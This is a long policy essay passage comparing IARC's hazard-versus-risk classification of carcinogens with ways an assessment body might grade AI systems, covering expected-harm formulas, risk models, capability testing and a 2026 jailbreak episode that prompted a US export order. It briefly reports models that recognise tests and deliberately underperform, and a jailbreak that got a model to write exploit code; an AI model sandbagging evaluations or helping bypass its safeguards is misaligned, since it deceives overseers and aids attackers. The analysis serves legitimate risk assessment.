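The five articles show that all kinds of readers could find the risk assessment on the day the hazard finding came out, and that even the outlet that led with cancer reported the limit. They are too few to show how the press as a whole behaved. We also can't credit the calmer tone to joint publication alone, because Group 2B is a much weaker finding than Group 1.

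### The case against hazard-only classes

A year after the meat announcement, ten toxicologists and other specialists published the fullest attack on IARC's approach. *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* (Boobis, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) argued that the classes rest on a mid-twentieth-century idea, when scientists hoped to sort chemicals into carcinogens and non-carcinogens and get rid of the carcinogens. That made sense if carcinogens were few and potent. But when researchers began feeding rodents the highest doses they could tolerate, about half of the chemicals tested caused tumours. So did about 60% of the medicines, including statins, which doctors prescribe to millions of people. One of the ten specialists worked for Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer, and several others were consultants, which is a reason to check their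 argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

Their best-known example is that processed meat shares Group 1 with sulphur mustard, the poison gas. They ask whether people should avoid meat entirely, as they would mustard gas, or accept mustard gas in moderation, as they do meat. The shared label doesn't help with that decision. They also quote an analogy from the charity Cancer Research UK, that a system like IARC's would put banana skins and cars in the same class because both definitely cause accidents.

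Boobis and colleagues then argue that such labels frighten the public, and that agencies spend time and money reassuring it. They say that manufacturers withdraw useful products and may replace them with less thoroughly tested ones, and that researchers keep studying substances long after the practical question is settled. For example, a US government test found in 1976 that chloroform caused cancer in animals, and scientists have published more than 90 papers on the subject since. If the top class fills up with minor dangers, people may also stop taking it seriously. The paper gives examples of these effects but doesn't measure how often they happen or what they cost.

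Some of these complaints are really about legislators. EU law bars pesticides whose ingredients regulators have classified as known or presumed human carcinogens, even though it also requires a full risk assessment of each use. Boobis and colleagues object to basing the ban on hazard alone. But the EU uses its own classification, adapted from a UN scheme, and lawmakers chose to make it trigger a ban when they could have required a risk assessment instead.

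The objection about high doses in rodents also applies less to IARC's upper classes, because under IARC's rules animal tests alone can't take an agent above Group 2B. The processed meat finding, for example, rests on studies of people eating ordinary amounts of meat.

A more awkward objection is that a hazard may not be the same everywhere. The American Chemistry Council (2018), in comments on the Preamble, argued that a hazard can depend on the dose and on how the agent enters the body. Its example was ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. Heavy drinking over many years causes cancer, but ethanol on the skin does not, and the council says the traces people swallow in other foods don't either. If that is right, "ethanol can cause cancer" is true only under certain conditions, which a hazard class alone omits.

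IARC can add such conditions without measuring anyone's risk, and sometimes does. In Pasqual and colleagues' list of agents, acetaldehyde, a chemical also found in polluted air, is in Group 2B on its own but in Group 1 when it is "associated with consumption of alcoholic beverages". Naming the circumstances in the classification answers much of the council's point about routes of exposure. It helps less with dose, because IARC often lacks the data needed to find the level below which an agent is harmless.

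Boobis and colleagues prefer the method of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can describe a substance as likely to cause cancer above a certain dose and not likely to below it. People learn far more from this than from the name of a hazard alone. But the agency can draw that line only when it has good evidence on how the substance causes tumours. Without that evidence, it assumes that findings in animals apply to humans and that even low doses carry some risk.

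### The case for naming the hazard first

Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, defended the programme against earlier critics. The 124 scientists who signed the paper call hazard assessment "an essential step" towards identifying and controlling carcinogens. They accept that it can't predict the size of a risk, because estimating that requires separate information on how the effect changes with exposure. Many of them had served in Working Groups, so they were partly defending their own work.

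Identifying a hazard has to come before measuring the risk, because nobody can estimate how many cancers a chemical causes without first having reason to think it causes any. Even Boobis and colleagues would keep hazard classes as an early warning, provided experts produced them quickly and treated them as preliminary. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should act on a hazard before someone has assessed the risk.

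IARC's staff answered Boobis and colleagues in a 2017 letter. According to Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques*, Dana Loomis and colleagues called the demand for a full risk assessment before any action "a political stance, not a scientific one". They have a point, because whether to act early or wait depends on how much harm people will accept in the meantime. But IARC also takes a position on values when it writes in its Preamble that the identification of a hazard "should trigger some action". Its position is mild, since it counts a risk assessment as one such action.

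ChemSec, a campaign group that wants industry to replace hazardous chemicals, argues more directly that companies can postpone a decision by citing the need for more data. Food Packaging Forum reports that the group also says the result of a risk assessment depends on the data used. The assessment requires measurements of exposure in many places over many years, and a manufacturer that expects bad news has little reason to pay for them. If regulators must wait for the figures, people remain exposed in the meantime.

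This argument is strongest for substances that nobody has measured and weakest for those like aspartame, which JECFA was reviewing for the third time. Boobis and colleagues drew roughly the same distinction in their reply to Loomis. They allowed that IARC's method has some value for poorly tested chemicals and for habits such as diet, but said that IARC should leave "data-rich compounds that require regulatory approval" to regulators. Food Packaging Forum points out that they don't say who would decide when a compound has become data-rich. Boobis and colleagues also explain that the law requires pesticide companies to supply the safety studies on their own products. Their rule would therefore end IARC's scrutiny of exactly the products for which the manufacturer has supplied much of the evidence.

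### Does IARC find that nearly everything causes cancer?

Critics often suggest that IARC's process is biased towards finding carcinogens. Pearce and colleagues responded by counting all the verdicts up to 2015, and IARC's online database now makes it possible to update the count.

| Class | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (carcinogenic) | 114 (12%) | 135 (13%) |
| Group 2A (probably carcinogenic) | 69 (7%) | 98 (9%) |
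| Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) | 283 (29%) | 329 (31%) |
| Group 3 (not classifiable) | 504 (52%) | 498 (47%) |
| Group 4 (probably not carcinogenic) | 1 | Abolished in 2019 |

Fewer than a quarter of the agents on IARC's list are in the two highest classes, and nearly half are in Group 3, so the charge that IARC calls everything a carcinogen is false even for the agents it has reviewed. IARC reviews only agents that somebody already has reason to suspect. If it chose substances at random, the share of carcinogens would almost certainly be much lower.

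However, the figures help IARC less than Pearce and colleagues suggest. Their paper counts Group 3 as evidence against bias, but "not classifiable" usually means that the Working Group could not tell. In more than fifty years, IARC has put only one substance in the class for agents that probably do not cause cancer. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Sausages and cancer*, it was caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon. A critic can fairly say that IARC almost never clears anything. This is partly because few people nominate a substance they believe is safe, and because showing that something does not cause cancer takes very strong evidence.

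Between the two counts, the three upper classes gained 96 agents and Group 3 lost six. This could be because Working Groups have become more willing to find a hazard, because the advisory groups have become better at choosing agents, or because new studies have moved old entries into higher groups, as when talc rose from Groups 2B and 3 to Group 2A. The totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

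A better test is whether the verdicts last. Boobis and colleagues complain that IARC never withdraws its warnings. Pearce and colleagues report that some agents have moved to a less certain class on review, but that no Working Group had ever reversed a verdict in Group 1, the most certain class, even when IARC reviewed all of them for its hundredth volume. That is reassuring about Group 1, though the reviewers worked for the same agency under much the same rules.

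### How people read the labels

IARC attaches no probabilities to "probably" and "possibly", so readers supply their own. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, asked 76 graduate students of health management to rate how likely a "possible" and a "probable" human carcinogen were to cause cancer, from 0% (definitely does not) to 100% (definitely does). The average for "possible" was 43%, and the most common answer was 50%. "Probable" averaged 60% among students who rated it first and 70% among those who had already rated "possible". Eleven students rated "probable" no higher than "possible".

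By this measure, many readers would take "possibly carcinogenic" to mean that aspartame is about as likely as not to cause cancer, an estimate the Working Group did not make. The study is small and more than thirty years old, but its averages are similar to those from other surveys that Spedden and Ryan cite, and health management students should be better than most people at interpreting such terms.

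Mistaking a hazard for a risk is a more serious error than misjudging a probability, and it seems to be common. In *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020) gave people short texts about mobile phones, a subject of public worry since IARC classified radio waves as possibly carcinogenic. Some texts presented a hazard identification and others a completed risk assessment. Most readers thought they had read a risk assessment, whichever version they got. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 review for the European Food Safety Authority, suggests three possible reasons. One is that the word "risk" often appeared in the hazard text, which blurred the difference. Another is that readers may follow a simple rule that a hazard is a risk, so anyone who reads that phones are possibly carcinogenic concludes that their own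 phone is dangerous, however little they use it.

IARC's change of title should help a little if the wording caused the confusion, but neither it nor more definitions will help if people simply equate hazard with risk. Training might help. The same review describes a course for food industry professionals, whose work is to control hazards. Before the course, fewer than a third of them could correctly define hazard and risk. Participants reported a better understanding afterwards, but no agency can train the general public this way.

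Even specialists can mistake a hazard classification for advice about safe amounts. *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*, a 2019 study of how to inform people about processed meat, refers in its introduction to WHO's "recommendation about safe levels of processed meat intake" and quotes the Group 1 classification in support. IARC had not recommended any level, and WHO had stated that the data did not show whether a safe level exists.

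It is less clear that misreading causes the alarm that Boobis and colleagues fear. For *Health Related Values and Preferences Regarding Meat Intake*, researchers told 304 adults about the cancer risks of eating meat. More than three-quarters were unwilling to give up red or processed meat, and over 80% of those were also unwilling to eat less. Three months later, 63% reported no change. But these people had received estimates of the risk, and the study did not compare them with people who had seen only a label. They may have been unwilling to change because the estimates kept them calm, or simply because they like meat.

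IARC can't be responsible for every exaggerated fear of cancer. *Mind the uncertainties* (Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 1,520 Swedish adults about factors that science has not established as causes of cancer. About 63% believed that food additives cause cancer, and 51% believed that stress does. People with a university education were more likely than others to believe that stress and burnt food cause cancer. The survey did not ask where these beliefs came from, so it can't show how much IARC's labels contributed.

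On this evidence, a class published alone will mislead many readers, however carefully IARC defines its terms. Withholding the class until someone has measured the risk would be worse where exposure is unknown, because people would get no warning. Judging by the aspartame announcement, a better arrangement is for a separate body to publish its risk estimate on the same day, in a unit people use, such as cans of drink. Where no such estimate exists, IARC can still name the circumstances in which the agent causes cancer and state next to the class that the size of the risk is unknown. Researchers have not yet tested whether readers understand a joint announcement better than a class alone.

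## How can an AI body separate what a system can do from the risk it poses?

An AI body that wants to publish a hazard finding alongside a risk estimate, as IARC and JECFA did for aspartame, first has to decide which facts about an AI system belong in each. Official definitions don't settle this. The International AI Safety Report's glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, which covers both a criminal's attack on a hospital and the AI model that helped write the code for it.

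A division closer to IARC's puts only the system's own properties on the hazard side. Its *capability* is what it can do when tested under given conditions, such as finding a flaw in a web browser and writing code to exploit it. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do without being pushed, such as inventing a source. The exposure side covers who has access to the system, how many they are, what they intend, and which safeguards limit harmful use.

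Testers need to check propensity separately, because a capability test can miss it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

On exposure, Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that only the company can use to models that anyone can download along with the training data and code. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), users can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and share copies, and the developer can't recall the model.

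*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, makes nearly the same distinction between hazard and exposure. It calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and a target with weak defences. For example, one OpenAI model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But someone using it to make a biological weapon would still need equipment, restricted materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures.

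### A formula for expected harm

For deliberate misuse, a simple formula combines the two sides:

expected harm = people with access × share who attempt harm × added chance of success due to the system × severity

The first two factors describe exposure. The third is the chance of success, which a more capable model raises and an effective filter lowers. Severity is the damage from one success.

The third factor counts only the *added* chance. A model adds nothing if it helps a skilled hacker who would have broken into the network anyway, or if it gives people only the help they can already get elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and they warn that small increases can accumulate. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the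 previous model, the total increase is five points, even though no single release looks alarming. An assessment body should therefore compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest rivals.

The following example uses invented numbers to compare two equally capable models. The developer of one gives access only to people it has vetted, while anyone can download the other.

| | Vetted access | Free download |
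|---|---|---|
| People with access | 2,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share who attempt harm in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected attempts a year | 0.02 | 500 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Expected extra successes a year | 0.001 | 25 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm a year | $10,000 | $250 million |

The expected harm is 25,000 times greater for the downloadable model, although both would receive the same hazard grade. The number of people with access accounts for a factor of 2,500, and the vetting accounts for a factor of ten.

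Suppose the second developer had instead kept the model on its own servers, with the same five million users, and used filters that cut the added chance of success from 5% to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall to $5 million a year. If the developer later published the weights and attackers removed the filters, expected harm would return to $250 million a year.

The share of people who attempt harm is the hardest number to estimate, because few people announce such plans. If somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand downloaders attempt harm, the expected harm is between $2.5 million and $2.5 billion a year. An assessment body could not defend a single figure within that range, but it could still rank the two models. Even if one in a thousand vetted users attempted harm and only one in a million downloaders did, the downloadable model would cause more expected harm, at $2.5 million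 a year compared with $1 million.

An average can also hide the differences between risks that matter most to a government. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $250 billion disaster has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $250 million, but a government would need to prepare for them very differently.

When the system itself causes the harm, no one has to attempt it, so the first two factors become the number of tasks people give the system and the share of those tasks in which it does something harmful, which depends on its propensity. A system that deletes the wrong files in one task out of a million will do so about 1,000 times in a billion tasks.

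### From a formula to a risk model

Jackson and colleagues compare two more detailed ways of doing this calculation. In the method Murray and colleagues published in 2025, modellers pick a scenario, such as a certain kind of criminal attacking a certain kind of company. They first use historical data to estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely the attacker is to complete every step, and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how far a model's score on a given benchmark should raise each estimate, and they answer with ranges. A computer draws many random combinations from those ranges to produce a range for yearly damage.

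The chain of steps matters because capability and risk don't rise in proportion. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If an AI system raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to almost 8%, so modest help at every step more than doubles the attacker's chance of success. But if one step is impossible without a material the attacker can't obtain, help with the other four adds nothing. A benchmark that tests only one step can't show which case applies.

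The other method, from Jackson and several colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. It covers defences as well as attacks and estimates the probability that harm will cross a set threshold, so a government could decide in advance what probability should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. But the method requires a great many estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination. The standard version also can't represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack.

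Both methods handle correlated factors poorly. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, but most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. Accounting for the links between factors soon becomes unmanageable, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Modellers also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so the workshop participants thought many estimates might be best read as lower bounds.

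For these reasons, participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models. If models built on different assumptions rank the same safeguard as the most useful, a policymaker can act on that ranking even when the models give different dollar estimates of the damage. In the invented example above, the ranking of the two access policies likewise holds over a range of assumptions that would change any single estimate.

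### Where the comparison with carcinogens breaks down

An AI system's measured capability depends on how people test it, even more than a chemical's test results depend on the dose or species. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard setup. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one would mislead readers.

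The error can be more serious when testers don't find a capability. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have gotten some models to hack better than they did in pre-release tests, by adding software that helps the model carry out tasks. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability. A system that succeeds at a test therefore has the capability under those conditions, but one that fails may have it too if the testers didn't try hard enough. Attackers will also adapt the setup, so a hazard grade should be based on the best result that a serious effort can produce and should describe that effort.

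AI systems also change faster than any formal review can keep up with. The American company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released its successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed on how often to update a risk model, but most thought that events, and not only a fixed schedule, should prompt updates. Such events include a much more capable release, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a key assumption. Capabilities usually carry over from one model to the next, so an old hazard grade remains a useful starting point, but propensities and safeguards can get better or worse, so the body would have to test them again.

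Safeguards are the hardest item to classify. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. An assessor who counts safeguards as part of the system would find two systems with different hazards, while one who counts them under exposure would find one hazardous model and two ways of exposing people to it.

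Whether the body counts filters as part of the system affects the grade even when expected harm stays the same. In the invented example, it would record an added chance of success of 0.1% if it counted the filters and 5% if it ignored them. Ignoring them is safer for a hazard grade, because filters can fail, thieves can steal weights and developers can change their policies. The body should therefore test the system twice, once with its safeguards off and once as the public gets it. The first test informs the hazard grade, and the difference between the two results shows how much the safeguards achieve. The body also has to record exactly what the testers removed, because some refusals come from the model's own training and are harder to switch off than an external filter.

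IARC's most secure findings rest on data about cancer in people. For AI, nobody has comparable data on the worst harms because they haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past events the way insurers check flood models against records of floods. Even for cyberattacks, which happen every day, records rarely show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers are also losing the comparison group of attacks carried out without it.

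*Uplift studies* come closest to an experiment. Researchers give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. For biological weapons, researchers have to use harmless substitute tasks, partly because the real ones could break national laws or international treaties. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no effect, but had small samples and soon became outdated. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. Such studies resemble IARC's animal and mechanistic evidence more than its human evidence. Under IARC's rules, animal tests alone can't take an agent above Group 2B. An AI body that copied this cap might be unable to put a catastrophic harm in its top class until the harm had happened.

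Publishing a finding can also change the exposure. A cancer warning gives people a reason to avoid the carcinogen, but a detailed account of what a model can do for attackers may attract them to it. The workshop participants favoured publishing general conclusions and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. Withholding those details protects the public but makes the finding harder for outsiders to check.

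### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI because Bengio and colleagues think the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. They attribute the dilemma to gaps in the science and to information that only developers have.

Testers can find out what a new model can do soon after they get access, but evidence about its effects depends on what people then do with it. Much of the delay in assessing risk comes from waiting for that evidence. Policymakers will therefore often have findings about a model's hazards long before anyone can estimate the risk well.

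In 2025, Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge of weapons, but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with stricter protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took extra precautions with some models that year. In IARC's terms, the developers responded to a suspected hazard by reducing exposure, without waiting for an estimate of the risk. This is easier to justify when the measure imposes little burden and can be reversed, as with a filter, than when it stops people from using a product altogether.

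The International AI Safety Report states its judgements in ordinary sentences, whereas IARC assigns a class. Its most systematic assessment is a table on cyber threats, with separate columns for the trend in attacks, the confirmed capabilities or uses of AI, and AI's likely part in the trend. It judges AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because AI is clearly capable of both and several sources report real use. It finds signs that AI can meaningfully help attackers steal data and passwords, but AI's contribution to the rise in these thefts appears limited and is probably secondary to other causes.

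This layout helps keep readers from mistaking a demonstrated ability for a demonstrated effect. However, the table gives no numbers for words such as "likely", so readers may interpret them as differently as the students in Spedden and Ryan's study interpreted "possible" and "probable".

### Claude Mythos Preview: a clear capability and an unclear effect

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it as separate abilities.

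The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model did even once.

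Sceptics had noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found two explanations. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models. Competent testers could therefore disagree about "Mythos Preview" because of the version they tested or the tests they used.

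The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Records from 21 organisations showed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the increase may reflect greater spending on the search. In curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

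None of this measures the risk to the public. Quinn, reporting on the British tests, wrote that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release hadn't led to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what a model can do, because the outcome also depends on safeguards, on defenders and on how many people tried to misuse it. Epoch AI concluded that if developers made these capabilities widely available, organisations would probably have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. An assessment body could likewise make its assumption about access explicit, by reporting a firm finding about capability and then stating what would happen under a named level of access.

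Epoch AI published the review on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Epoch AI expected its conclusions to hold for the new model, which Anthropic described as only modestly better on cyber tasks.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to users on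 1 July.

The order followed a report of a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Scoop*, 2026). According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, and prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

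Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the bypass simple and said other available models could do the same, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Freifeld, writing for Reuters, Lutnick also cited in his letter an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models.

These arguments concern different factors in the formula. Lutnick was worried about who had access and what they intended. His officials thought the safeguards had failed and that attackers would gain a dangerous ability. Anthropic answered that the model added almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success. If that was right, expected harm would barely rise however many people had access. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce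 the same demonstration.

Anthropic's test shows what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, but officials could still reasonably ask whether similar prompts would unlock something worse, since the same underlying model powers Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards found them extremely strong. But both statements come from the company whose product was at stake, and the government gave the public little to compare them with. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security, a legal publication, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

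The order also shows how crude a response can be when nobody has separated the factors. The government wanted to keep the models from certain foreign users, but as a result nobody could use them, including people working to defend software. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress warned that the order might set a precedent for other developers and for researchers.

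When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic describes no change to the underlying model. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests, and it had promised the government more testing and information. As far as the public record shows, the hazard stayed the same, and the government changed its mind because of measures to limit exposure to it.

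With standing access to the models, an assessment body could have repeated the test on rival systems and published the result, so the public would not have had to rely on Anthropic for it. The body could not have overruled Lutnick, but it could have stated which of the government's concerns the result addressed. A finding that weaker models can do the same would have counted against the officials' claim about dangerous capabilities. It would not have settled whether foreign intelligence services could obtain something worse from Mythos 5.

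Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of its four criteria measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of task it works for. The other two measure how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily people can find it. The two pairs roughly correspond to hazard and exposure, and the scale would have given both sides a common vocabulary in June. It leaves out how many people have access to the model and how many of them want to do harm, so it does not measure the risk to society.

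### Three ways to issue a judgement

An AI body could follow IARC and issue only a hazard grade. It might report strong evidence that a system can write working exploits for known flaws when its safeguards are off, and state the date and setup of the test. Other testers could repeat the work, and the body would not have to guess how many criminals will try to use the system this way. The grade would remain valid if the developer changed who had access.

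But the two models in the invented example would get the same grade despite a 25,000-fold difference in expected harm. The top class would also fill up quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a grade that only one restricted model holds now may apply to a free download within a year. A minister who mistakes the grade for a risk estimate may impose restrictions that the exposure doesn't justify.

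In the second design, one group issues a hazard grade and another issues a risk grade. Software testers would judge capability and propensity, while people who know about attackers, defences and how products reach users would estimate the risk. This would make it easier to see what a dispute is about. Anthropic and the officials, for example, could have agreed on what the underlying model could do while still arguing about what the bypass added. When a developer changed its access policy, only the risk group would have to revise its grade, and if a company or government pressed that group to lower its estimate, the hazard grade would not change.

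This design is the hardest to staff. Jackson and colleagues report that people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce, and two groups would compete for them. The risk group would also need information about users that is held mostly by developers. If the risk group were slow, the hazard grade would circulate alone and mislead people as IARC's classes do. The two verdicts might also seem to conflict, as "limited" and "not convincing" did for aspartame. Without a written rule on safeguards, both groups could count them, or each could assume that the other had.

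A single group could instead weigh all the factors and issue one risk judgement. Policymakers would get an answer to the question they face, and nobody would have to decide whether a filter belongs in the capability assessment or the risk assessment. The group could also account for interactions, such as a more capable model attracting more attackers.

The drawback of a combined judgement is that readers couldn't tell what drove it. In the example, changing the assumed share of downloaders who attempt harm moved the result a thousandfold, and nobody can measure that share well. A company that wanted a milder verdict, or a campaigner who wanted a harsher one, would only have to win the argument over that assumption. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw a similar weakness in the IPCC, where seeking consensus lets governments that prefer low estimates press for them. A combined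 judgement would also go out of date quickly. A judgement on Fable 5 would have needed revision when Anthropic withdrew the model in June and again when the model returned with a new filter, although its underlying capability did not change.

The second design fits the evidence best because it separates results that testers can repeat from estimates that rest on guesses about people. Its most important rule should be that the hazard group tests with safeguards off, while the risk group accounts for the safeguards in the public version. The risk group should give a range for each level of access and publish its assumptions unless doing so would help an attacker. If it can't produce a useful range in time, the body should still publish the hazard grade and state that the size of the risk is unknown.

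## Who should be allowed to judge, and who should only observe?

The people who know a product best have often worked for the company that makes it, while people with no ties to the industry may never have seen how it is made. An assessment body therefore has to decide what role, if any, to give experts who have a stake in the result. IARC allows them to take part in the discussion but not in the decision.

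### Five roles at an IARC meeting

IARC admits five kinds of participant, with different rights.

| Role | Write text | Join discussions | Take part in the classification | Serve as chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited Specialists | Only on exposure | Yes | No | No |
| Representatives of health agencies | No | When the chairs allow it | No | No |
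| Observers | No | When the chairs allow it | No | No |
| IARC secretariat | When the chairs need or request it | Yes | Only to explain the Preamble | No |

IARC finds most Working Group members by searching the scientific literature, and since 2006 it has also encouraged the public to nominate experts. It considers expertise, the absence of conflicts of interest, and whether the group includes a range of scientific approaches and views. Members serve as individuals and don't represent an employer or a government. When the meeting opens, they can endorse the chair IARC has picked or propose someone else.

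Invited Specialists have critical knowledge but also a conflict of interest serious enough to keep them out of the Working Group. IARC invites only a few. An engineer from a chemical plant, for example, might know which workers breathed in a substance and at what concentrations. The engineer could speak throughout the meeting and write about exposure, but could not write about whether the substance causes cancer.

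Health agencies send representatives because the subject of the meeting matters to their work. An agency may also have approved the product under review, and if its staff could vote, they would be judging their employer's past decision. Observers need scientific credentials, and IARC tries to balance the constituencies they come from. A company whose observer has watched the meeting will find it harder to claim falsely that the group ignored the evidence, and if the group did ignore it, the observer can report that.

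The power of IARC's staff is the least visible. Staff can't vote, but they recruit the Working Group, run the first literature search and decide which interests amount to a conflict. They also declare their own interests, and IARC itself assesses those declarations. The main outside check on these choices is publicity, so anyone who suspects IARC of recruiting sympathetic scientists has to argue from the names it publishes.

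### What experts must declare

IARC requires experts to complete the World Health Organization's declaration of interests before it invites them to a meeting. The form covers employment, consulting, financial interests and research funding, including money that goes to the expert's institution. Experts must also declare payments for testifying in court, as well as non-financial interests such as public statements and positions on the subject of the meeting.

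IARC publishes a summary of these interests with the participants' names about two months before the meeting. Participants update their forms when the meeting opens, and IARC discloses the relevant interests to everyone present and in the finished volume. The ban on lobbying complements the declarations, because a company could otherwise offer a participant a contract after the form was signed.

Declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. IARC decides whether the interest warrants limiting the expert's role, and its Preamble sets no financial threshold above which an expert must step aside. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, also accepts that an interest is not necessarily a conflict. But EFSA's *Trusted science* describes unconditional restrictions on people who work for the food industry or hold financial investments. IARC's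 discretion lets it keep an expert whose interest is trivial, but a fixed rule is easier to defend against complaints of unequal treatment or favouritism.

Some interests require only a small restriction, such as barring members from leading the discussion of their own studies. Working Group members should also avoid consulting and other paid activities related to the agent until IARC publishes the full volume.

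### Complaints about who gets a vote

The conflict-of-interest rules come close to excluding all industry scientists, though the Preamble doesn't do so explicitly. Anyone who works for a manufacturer has a financial interest in its products, so company toxicologists who ran the safety studies on a pesticide are unlikely to get a vote on it. One of the ten specialists who attacked IARC's hazard classes in 2016 worked for Syngenta and could hardly have joined a Working Group on a Syngenta pesticide. Industry scientists may know things about the tests that were never published in a journal, and they can reasonably resent a rule that seems to imply they are dishonest.

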